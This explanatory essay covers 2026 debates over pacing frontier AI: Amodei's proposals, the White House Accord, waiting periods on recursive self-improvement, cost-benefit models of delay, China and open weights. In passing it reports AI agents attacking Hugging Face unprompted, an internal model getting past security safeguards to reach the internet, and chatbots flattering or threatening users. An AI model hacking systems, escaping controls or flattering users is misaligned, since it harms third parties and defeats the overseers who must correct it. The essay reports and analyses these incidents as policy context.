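He first argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research faster. Independent support came in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the change to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

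His other reason was an incident that summer, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same flaws could exist within 6 to 12 months. He worries that it might take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He sees unreleased models, but he gives no calculation to support this forecast.

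Amodei believes that even an extra year or two spent on alignment, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk. He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody had a good use for the time. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn how to align powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can study how it happens.

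This argument is stronger for alignment research than for rules. The 2023 letter also called for time to write shared safety standards, and Congress didn't need powerful models to start building a testing system. The argument could also justify putting off a slowdown indefinitely, because researchers will always learn more from next year's models than from this year's. Amodei can reply that the dangerous behaviour now exists in a form that people can study while the damage is still small.

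### Embedded evaluators and coordination

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order: embedded evaluators, coordination among democracies, and global coordination.

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who works inside a company with employee-like access. Amodei wants every frontier developer to admit a team of them, from METR or a similar organisation. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Without evaluators inside, a developer could train a model and use it in its own research for months without outsiders knowing.

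Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for competitors, and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. But bank supervisors have legal powers, while a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes awkward. Even legal powers are not always enough. Federal Reserve supervisors identified weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it failed in 2023 but did not make the bank fix them in time.

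Coordination among democracies would mean their frontier companies agreeing on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back may face antitrust problems, and Amodei says some forms of coordination will need government support. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments agreed in November that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which is much easier to agree on than limits on progress.

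The United States and its allies would seek global coordination through agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China, while keeping export controls and taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Amodei has since welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

OpenAI's Sam Altman, xAI's Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all agreed with the essay within hours, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented, and President Trump soon dismissed fears of AI as a hoax. An executive can endorse a general plan without giving up much, as Musk had already done by signing the 2023 pause letter.

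### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

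1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
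4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The company's own staff, an outside organisation it chooses, and its own directors therefore do the checking. The companies also promised to meet regularly to update their standards. The accord sets no penalty for a breach and creates no new regulatory requirements, Mascellino reports. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories said that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

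Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, but the resemblance is loose. An auditor who visited once a year, with far less access than an employee, could arguably satisfy the wording. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance, so a developer could comply fully while moving as fast as it can. The accord could still be useful, because directors who have received a written report of a problem cannot later claim that nobody told them.

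The signatories read it differently from some of the president's advisers. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as done.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei's November essay, published on the 30th, outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles.

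A company would have to assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly report serious incidents. Anthropic had long supported such assessments for models on sale. Extending them to internal use matters because the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during companies' own tests, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

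**Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model. Amodei had already asked for compulsory testing in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

The November version adds that the government should be able to block a release, or even internal training and use, when the risk to the public is unacceptable. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He still supports giving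 the government this power, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own activities.

Embedded evaluators, which Anthropic adopted voluntarily, would become compulsory for all frontier companies. The evaluators would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate, as well as whether they operate as the company describes. This would make the arrangement much closer to bank supervision, since no company could dismiss the evaluators.

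**A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the period substantially. The aim is to stay away from what he calls "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human taking part or understanding the process. He thinks this may be possible soon. He places it at one end of a spectrum, with uses of AI that are already years old at the other, such as filtering data or making calculations on developers' chips more efficient.

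During a wait of this kind, the company can continue its research with its previous model. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, then the work done in a wait of *w* days would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new model, so the company loses *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. In a 60-day wait, it loses 12 days if the new model would speed up research by a quarter, and 54 days if the new model would speed it up tenfold. The rule would therefore delay ordinary progress only a little, and would have the most effect on the runaway progress that Amodei fears. It would also give evaluators time to examine a model before the company uses it to develop its successor.

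A company could get around the speed limit by making many small improvements, none of which counts as "significantly greater capabilities", or by describing its work as safety research. The boundary between safety and capabilities work is often unclear, since training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Somebody inside the company would have to judge such cases, so the speed limit probably depends on embedded evaluators.

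**Pacing the frontier.** The government would slow development by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". For example, it might block a model that can break into well-defended networks until the developer shows that thieves could not steal the model's weights. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors can measure compute, whereas a threshold requires someone to decide how much safety is enough. But a cap would also restrict harmless experiments, and like any compute limit, it would go out of date.

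Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states could pass stricter rules in most areas. He also wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who criticises much else in the essay, strongly agrees with him on both points.

### What the companies have done so far

Anthropic has put two of the five principles into practice in some form. Besides admitting embedded evaluators, after training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve future ones. It may still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Amodei calls the wait an experiment. Compulsory testing, the government's power to block models and the 60-to-90-day wait are still proposals.

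Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest, so that it can better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), no incident caused the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if progress is unsatisfactory. Dozens of technical staff have moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

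Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic is also pausing the general release of new advanced models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. The pause protects the public from misuse but does little to slow frontier development, because a company can keep training and using models it does not sell. If it does so for long, its staff will have abilities that nobody outside can use, or perhaps even know about. A release pause without outside evaluators could therefore worsen the concentration of power.

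Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On the same day as Amodei's November essay, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, to be revised over time. Their proposal is a little closer to prohibition than Amodei's because it would cap how capable AI becomes, while he mainly wants to control how fast it progresses. Both approaches need an agreed measure of capability. Parekh notes that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new one based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

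Google's position is less clear. Hassabis endorsed the September essay and Pichai signed the accord, so the company has promised the four layers of controls. But according to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models the day before Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

### How much time this buys

Lifland used a model of how AI progress might accelerate to estimate how much the steps would delay it. If the law imposed a 60-to-90-day wait on every small improvement from January 2027, AI would fully automate AI research about 2 months later than otherwise, and would be able to do nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later. Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration, would delay these milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively.

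He estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he suspects the estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges and depend on a speculative model. The comparison between them is more informative. A short delay before each model joins the research effort postpones dangerous capabilities by more than a single, longer delay to one stage of training.

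Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, listed since 19 November, rose 15.9 percent on the day he announced it. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that shareholders will punish any company that slows down.

### Too vague or too slow?

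Twelve days before the November essay, the policy writer Anton Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice. He likes the idea of choosing a speed that institutions can handle, and prefers it to a pause, after which development might resume in worse conditions. But he warns that a vague plan lets supporters claim benefits it would never deliver and opponents attack things nobody proposed. In an emergency, politicians might then adopt whatever flawed version was available. Mowshowitz also began his review of the November essay by asking what it means to pace the frontier and which concrete steps that requires.

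The November essay partly answers this. It specifies how long the waiting periods would last, names the activities that need a risk assessment and distinguishes training from internal use and release. It leaves the hardest terms undefined, including what counts as a significantly more capable model and how much risk is unacceptable. Legislators often leave such details to an agency, but these definitions would determine whether the law slowed anyone down.

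Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, has the opposite complaint, that the numbers are now clear and far too small. He had compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After the November essay, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revised the second figure to 85. He calculates that if people lose control after six more generations of models, six waits of 14 days would delay that loss by 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the proposed legal wait would delay it by 12 to 18 months. Both figures are generous, since he assumes that no progress happens during a wait.

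Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait by itself. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. But Anthropic's competitors are only months behind. If it alone waited 90 days after each model, they would soon overtake it, and the frontier would move at their speed. A unilateral stop might still shock governments into acting, as its supporters hope. And he is right that nothing about the safety problem implies a wait of 14 days, which looks more like the delay Anthropic thinks it can accept without losing its lead.

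Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders have to take this on trust, particularly because the company dropped a similar pledge it made in 2023. For now, he thinks that stopping is infeasible and undesirable, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

Lifland's main disagreement is about how long those choices would take. He thinks aligning superintelligence with high confidence requires many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. If one or two extra years are enough, American companies could perhaps take them under American law. If the work takes ten, pacing cannot succeed without China, and the slowdown would closely resemble a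 conditional ban.

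## The case for continuing at full speed

Prohibition and pacing both give up time in exchange for safety, and supporters of full speed think this is a bad trade. They argue that delay leads to avoidable deaths and lost prosperity, that it lets an authoritarian rival take the lead, and that developers learn to make AI safe by putting it into use and correcting what goes wrong. These arguments are independent, so someone who does not care which country leads may still support full speed to get a cure for Alzheimer's disease ten years sooner.

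### What a year's delay costs in lives

About 60 million people die each year, and about 8.2 billion are alive. If advanced AI would prevent a fraction *f* of a year's deaths, delaying it by a year costs 60 million × *f* lives. Extinction would cost 8.2 billion. Counting only people now alive, the delay breaks even when it cuts the chance of extinction by

(60 million × *f*) ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7 × *f* percentage points.

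If AI would prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay has to lower the risk by a little under 0.4 percentage points to be justified. That is easier if the risk is high to begin with. If AI would prevent every death, the delay has to remove about a fourteenth of the risk for someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent, and nearly three quarters for someone who puts the risk at 1 percent. The larger reduction would be hard to achieve with a year of research.

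The answer also depends on who counts and how:

| What counts | Break-even if AI prevents all deaths | Break-even if AI prevents a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Lives of people now alive | 0.73 points | 0.07 points |
| Life-years of people now alive | 0.37 points | 0.04 points |
| Lives, with ten future people for each living one | 0.07 points | 0.007 points |

The life-years row assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that someone whose death AI prevents gains only 20, because most people who die in a given year are old. If AI also stopped ageing, the people it saved would have as many years left as everyone else, and the figure would return to 0.73. The last row counts about 80 billion future people, or roughly 600 years of births at the present rate. Extinction would prevent all of these people from living, but a year's delay would not harm most of them. The argument from lives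 is therefore much weaker for anyone who gives future people substantial weight.

Delaying AI can lose as many lives when its benefits arrive gradually as when they arrive all at once. Suppose AI would prevent 10 percent of deaths in its first year, 20 percent in its second and so on, levelling off at 50 percent in its fifth. A one-year delay would then leave an extra 10 percent of deaths unprevented in each of five years. That adds up to half a year's deaths, the same total as if AI had prevented 50 percent from the start. The loss is smaller if later lives count for less, or if ordinary medicine would have found the same cures in the meantime.

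Supporters of pacing cannot easily dismiss the harm of delaying AI's benefits. Amodei begins his September essay by saying he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

### Growth against extinction

Delay postpones prosperity too. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by *g* = 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a chance *δ* of killing everyone. Another year is worth the risk as long as

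*δ* × *v* < *g*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Eventually the society should stop.

If *δ* is 1 percent, the society should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a number, *γ*, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher when people are more averse to risk. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and *v* reaches 10 only after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. When *γ* is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of wealth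 can exceed. With *γ* = 2, the society stops after 4.5 years, 57 percent richer, having run a 4 percent risk. If *δ* is 2 percent, it should never start in either case. Jones says his values for *δ* are "completely made up", so the results mainly show how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions.

His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the moment of adoption, and finds the highest level worth accepting:

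| Aversion to risk (*γ*) | Growth rises from 2% to 10% | Consumption becomes infinite at once | Growth rises to 10% and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If *γ*, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer life justifies a much larger risk, because extinction and ordinary death both cut lives short. Supporters of full speed should therefore emphasize medical advances more than wealth.

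These thresholds compare using AI now with never using it, but the dispute is mostly about when to use it. In the same model, if a one-year delay means that growth rises to 10 percent one year later and death rates are unchanged, the delay is as bad as about 0.7 percentage points of extinction risk under logarithmic utility and 0.2 points with *γ* = 2. Lost prosperity therefore matters at most about as much as lost lives, and probably less.

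When Jones gives the future more weight and assumes AI halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent because, without AI, all future generations would live shorter lives. If AI could arrive safely a decade later, nearly all of those people would still get the longer lives. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses to Jones's model and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found them optimal in some cases.

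### Bostrom's risky surgery

The case for speed has unexpected support from Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people worry about the subject. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Without it, everyone alive will die within decades, at a rate of 170,000 people a day. Superintelligence might cure ageing and disease, and might also protect people from other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics.

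He counts only people who already exist and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, he calculates, they could expect about 1,400 years. Building it at once with a chance *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. The first number mostly reflects the size of the assumed prize. As Bostrom notes, few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

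His models of timing are more useful because they allow for waiting while safety improves. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best wait is 8 months. If it halves each year, the best wait is 2.6 years. If it falls by only a hundredth each year, waiting gains too little and launching at once is best. Discounting future years of life by 3 percent a year lengthens the 8-month wait to 2.6 years. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by a hundredth each year, the same discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

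A simplification in the basic model makes these waits too short. The model gives everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which produces the right average lifespan, but deaths come mostly in old age, and only about 1 person in 137 actually dies each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in risk is greater than the death rate times the chance of a successful launch. If a 20 percent risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting gains 2 percentage points in the first year. At Bostrom's death rate it also loses 2 points (2.5 × 0.8), so the decision is nearly a tie. At the real rate it loses only 0.6, and waiting remains worthwhile until the risk is down to about 7 percent, roughly ten years later. The best wait would be somewhat shorter than that, since people now alive would be older by then and dying faster. Even so, correcting the death rate turns a case for speed into a case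 for a long slowdown, provided safety work can cut the risk by a tenth every year.

Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom finds that the best plan is to build general AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after general AI exists, when researchers can study the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones. Pausing then would be difficult because rivals would be close behind and the product would be at its most valuable. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

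*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as posted on a discussion forum, calls it "plausible" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. The version on its author's website calls this "clear", which is harder to defend. The best date for superintelligence also differs between people. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose by gambling on an early arrival, so if a healthy professional in a rich country calls for a long pause, part of the burden would fall on them.

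In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström classes the paper as accelerationism, the view that AI should advance faster, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A simpler objection is that living people care about more than how long they live. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter wrote that they want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Someone who replied agreed, but defended the existing-people view as one voice in a "moral parliament". That seems right, but a government that also considered the other views would wait longer. An earlier analysis, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people would rationally accept even more.

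### Slowing down and China

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers and was the White House AI czar until March, answered Amodei's September essay the same night. The Next Web's *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that he told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, since they *are* the frontier, but to stop asking for anything in return. He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed an approval process that would override product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. In his view, liability and market pressure already discipline developers. If the companies did not slow down voluntarily, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation to their own advantage.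 CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reports his view that the public concern "is becoming a panic".

Sacks is right to be suspicious when competitors ask for permission to hold back together, since antitrust law exists largely to stop that. But he advised them simply to agree not to build superintelligence. If that agreement is already legal, the companies can't use antitrust law as an excuse for not making it, and if it's illegal, he was advising them to break the law. Liability also works only when someone is left to sue after the harm and the company can pay.

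His dare also fits poorly with the argument about China, because a voluntary slowdown would let adversaries catch up just as surely as a compulsory one. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sacks and other influential technology figures warned that same Saturday that a slowdown would have this effect.

Trump made the argument about China himself the next day, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details, and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that holding an emergency session of Congress to regulate AI would mean losing the race to China (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*).

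By Monday, 14 September, Trump had hardened his position, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. In posts that Schwartz (2026) quotes in *Trump Says AI Doesn’t Need More Guardrails*, Trump called the campaign against AI and data centres a conspiracy that pleased only China, and wondered why industry leaders wanted regulation that could bankrupt them.

Trump softened again within weeks. He signed the accord with the companies on 29 September, and on 4 October he announced a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He has gone from calling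 the danger a hoax to calling it manageable, but he still opposes strong binding rules.

Amodei accepts part of the argument about China. He wrote in September that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious security risk. He and the administration disagree about whether to use any of that lead for safety. If the lead is about seven months, as Epoch AI's index suggests, American companies could spend three months on testing and still be ahead. The argument therefore limits how long a slowdown without China could last, but does not rule out a slowdown.

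The earlier calculation can also include competition with China. Suppose that a year's delay made a Chinese developer 20 percentage points more likely to build superintelligence first, and that its system would be 5 percentage points more likely to cause extinction than an American one. The delay would then add 0.2 × 5 = 1 percentage point of risk, enough to cancel a fairly large gain in safety. If Chinese developers were equally careful, the delay would add nothing to the risk of extinction. Many people would still object to an authoritarian government controlling the technology, even if everyone survived.

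### Finding faults by using the system

Developers cannot foresee everything that millions of people will do with a product. OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment, in which a company releases systems in steps, watches what goes wrong and corrects it before the next step. Supporters of full speed think this makes AI safer than keeping it in a laboratory until somebody proves it safe.

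One example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. It had scored well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Users complained almost immediately, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release. It later added flattery to its pre-release checks.

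Microsoft had a similar experience in February 2023, when its Bing chatbot threatened some users and told a journalist that it loved him. Very long conversations brought out behaviour that Microsoft's testing had missed. Within ten days of the launch, the company capped conversations at five exchanges, a crude fix that it later relaxed.

In both cases the fault was obvious, the harm was limited, and the company could change the product on its own servers. The method works less well without these conditions. Users easily notice when a chatbot flatters them, but they would not notice if it inserted subtle weaknesses into code. And once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw them from the people who downloaded them.

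Deadly failures can teach people a great deal. In 1954 two Comet jet airliners broke up in flight within three months, killing 56 people. Engineers repeatedly pressurised a Comet fuselage in a water tank until it cracked, and traced the accidents to metal fatigue. Designers of later aircraft used what they learned. This worked because people were still alive to investigate and airlines could ground the remaining planes. Nobody would be left to investigate an extinction, and people who had permanently lost control of AI might understand what went wrong but be unable to fix it.

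Deployment can therefore help with irreversible failures only by revealing milder versions of them first. The break-ins of summer 2026 may be an example, but they happened during companies' own tests, which suggests that people can learn a lot from a system before selling it. Bostrom's model depends on the same point, because its most productive safety work happens after general AI exists and before wide deployment. Jones also cites research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that when a transformative technology's harms are partly irreversible, it can be best to adopt it later.

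Even good test results would leave a lot of doubt. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a given chance of causing catastrophe fails each safety test with that same probability. If nothing changes between tests, a system with a 50 percent risk has only a 3 percent chance of passing five in a row. The chance rises to 33 percent for a system with a 20 percent risk and 59 percent for one with a 10 percent risk. Such tests would catch a very dangerous system but could hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, a difference of more than 800 million expected deaths.

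### An accelerationist argument for pacing

Someone who wants advanced AI as soon as possible might still support a slower pace now. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, the technology writer Venkatesh Rao (2026) sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The line adapts a military saying that careful movements save time by preventing mistakes.

Nuclear power shows how an industry can lose decades. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators did not approve construction of another reactor until 2012. The accident was only part of the cause, since rising costs had already reduced orders, but it turned much of the public against the technology even though it killed nobody.

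Slowing AI development could save time overall by preventing a longer halt. If a serious AI accident would lead governments to halt development for five years, then by a rough calculation a three-month slowdown would make up for its own delay by making such an accident 5 percentage points less likely. A two-year slowdown would have to make it 40 points less likely, so the argument supports short waits and careful testing much better than a long pause. It also depends on the public reacting to a disaster by stopping AI, but a government that believed it was in a race with China might speed up instead.

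## The case for spreading power among more developers

Supporters of wider distribution think the greatest danger is that a few people will control general AI. They do not trust today's leading companies to set the speed of development, because a slowdown arranged by those companies could preserve their lead. They want many more people to be able to use, study and build advanced models, and they would rely on society's defences to limit misuse.

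### Howard's warning about licensing

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made an early version of this argument a few months after the 2023 pause letter. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responded to a proposal for government standards and licences for the most capable models. Many of the people who wrote that proposal had links to OpenAI and Google.

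Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. A regulator who insists on guaranteed safety must therefore bar the public from the model itself and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. The company's own staff still have the full model, which they can retrain, study and use without limits. If AI becomes extremely powerful, this small group does too, and everyone else who wants power will try to join it or steal from it. He writes that a board that licensed new developers would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

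He would regulate how people use AI instead of how companies develop it. People who cause harm with AI would be liable for it, operators would have to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and governments would protect likely targets, such as machines that print DNA.

Howard assumed that an outsider could train a competitive model for about $100 million, which thousands of companies could afford. Frontier models now cost billions, so full access is harder to get than he expected, which seems to strengthen his worry about concentration. The break-ins of summer 2026 seem to weaken his case for leaving development unregulated. They began in the companies' own tests, so rules that covered only customers would have missed them, whereas Howard wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it.

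### Defences that work against anyone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, developed the argument more fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and they compare two ways of preparing for misuse. Nonproliferation keeps powerful models in few hands, through licences or limits on open weights. Resilience improves society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whoever causes it.

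Advocates of spreading power prefer resilience to restrictions on access. The cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling, so restrictions eventually fail, and a society that had relied on them would be unprepared. Restrictions also leave everyone dependent on a few models, so a single flaw can cause widespread damage.

Email providers' filters work better than restrictions on AI models at stopping phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to steal passwords. An accountant and a thief could ask a model for the same email about an unpaid invoice, so the model has no basis for refusing only the thief. The email provider can see who sent the message, where its links lead and how many other people received it. Its filters also stop phishing emails that people write themselves.

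Resilience works when defenders get many chances to learn. An email filter handles millions of attacks and can let some through without disaster, whereas the first engineered pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone developed a vaccine. Resilience is a good defense against fraud and much ordinary hacking, but a weaker one against biological weapons. It also takes time to build. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change is mainly about how fast people adopt AI, so rapid laboratory progress does not refute it. However, attackers may adopt new tools much faster than hospitals and water companies do.

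### What open weights spread

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can do things that a paid service usually prevents or limits. They can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot read their data, raise the price or cut them off. They can modify it, for example by training it further on medical records. Independent researchers can also study how it works inside and test claims about its safety.

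These abilities give users real protection from a developer that abuses its position. Andy Konwinski, co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives a recent example in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Anthropic adopted a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. It reversed the policy after researchers complained. A developer could not secretly do the same to a model already running on someone else's computer.

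But anyone who downloads open weights still needs computers to run the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Loading the model therefore takes at least 13 of these chips, and serving many users requires far more. Developers also rarely publish their training data, and downloading the weights does not provide the compute or staff needed to train a successor.

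Open weights weaken a developer's control over people who use its existing models much more than its control over future models. If the company behind a popular open model stops releasing new weights, users can keep the old version, but it will fall further behind newer models over time.

### A public research commons

Konwinski argues that the best scientists can now reach the frontier only by joining one of a few secretive companies, so a small number of executives decide which research happens. He proposes a research commons, shared by universities, companies and the public, with enough compute, talent and access to the best models for independent scientists to work at the frontier. Governments and philanthropists would help pay for it.

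He thinks this would also make AI safer. Medicine and aviation improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and he wants more researchers working on the dangers of AI for the same reason. He also points to the internet, which its designers built on open standards although telecommunications companies had strong incentives to close it. Industries grew on a network that no company owned. The comparison is less encouraging than he suggests, because a few companies came to dominate search, social media and cloud computing on that open network.

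Konwinski concedes that the commons would not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that having fewer resources would lead its researchers to find better methods. A commons that spent $1 billion a year on compute would spend about 4 percent of what OpenAI probably spends on research compute. That could pay for a lot of safety research and independent testing, but it would not give the public a say in whether OpenAI trains its next model unless a government acted on the commons' findings.

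### When competitors agree to slow down

A joint slowdown would let a few competitors make a decision that affects everyone. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually judge agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning courts condemn them without considering their justification. The classic examples are agreements to fix prices or limit output.

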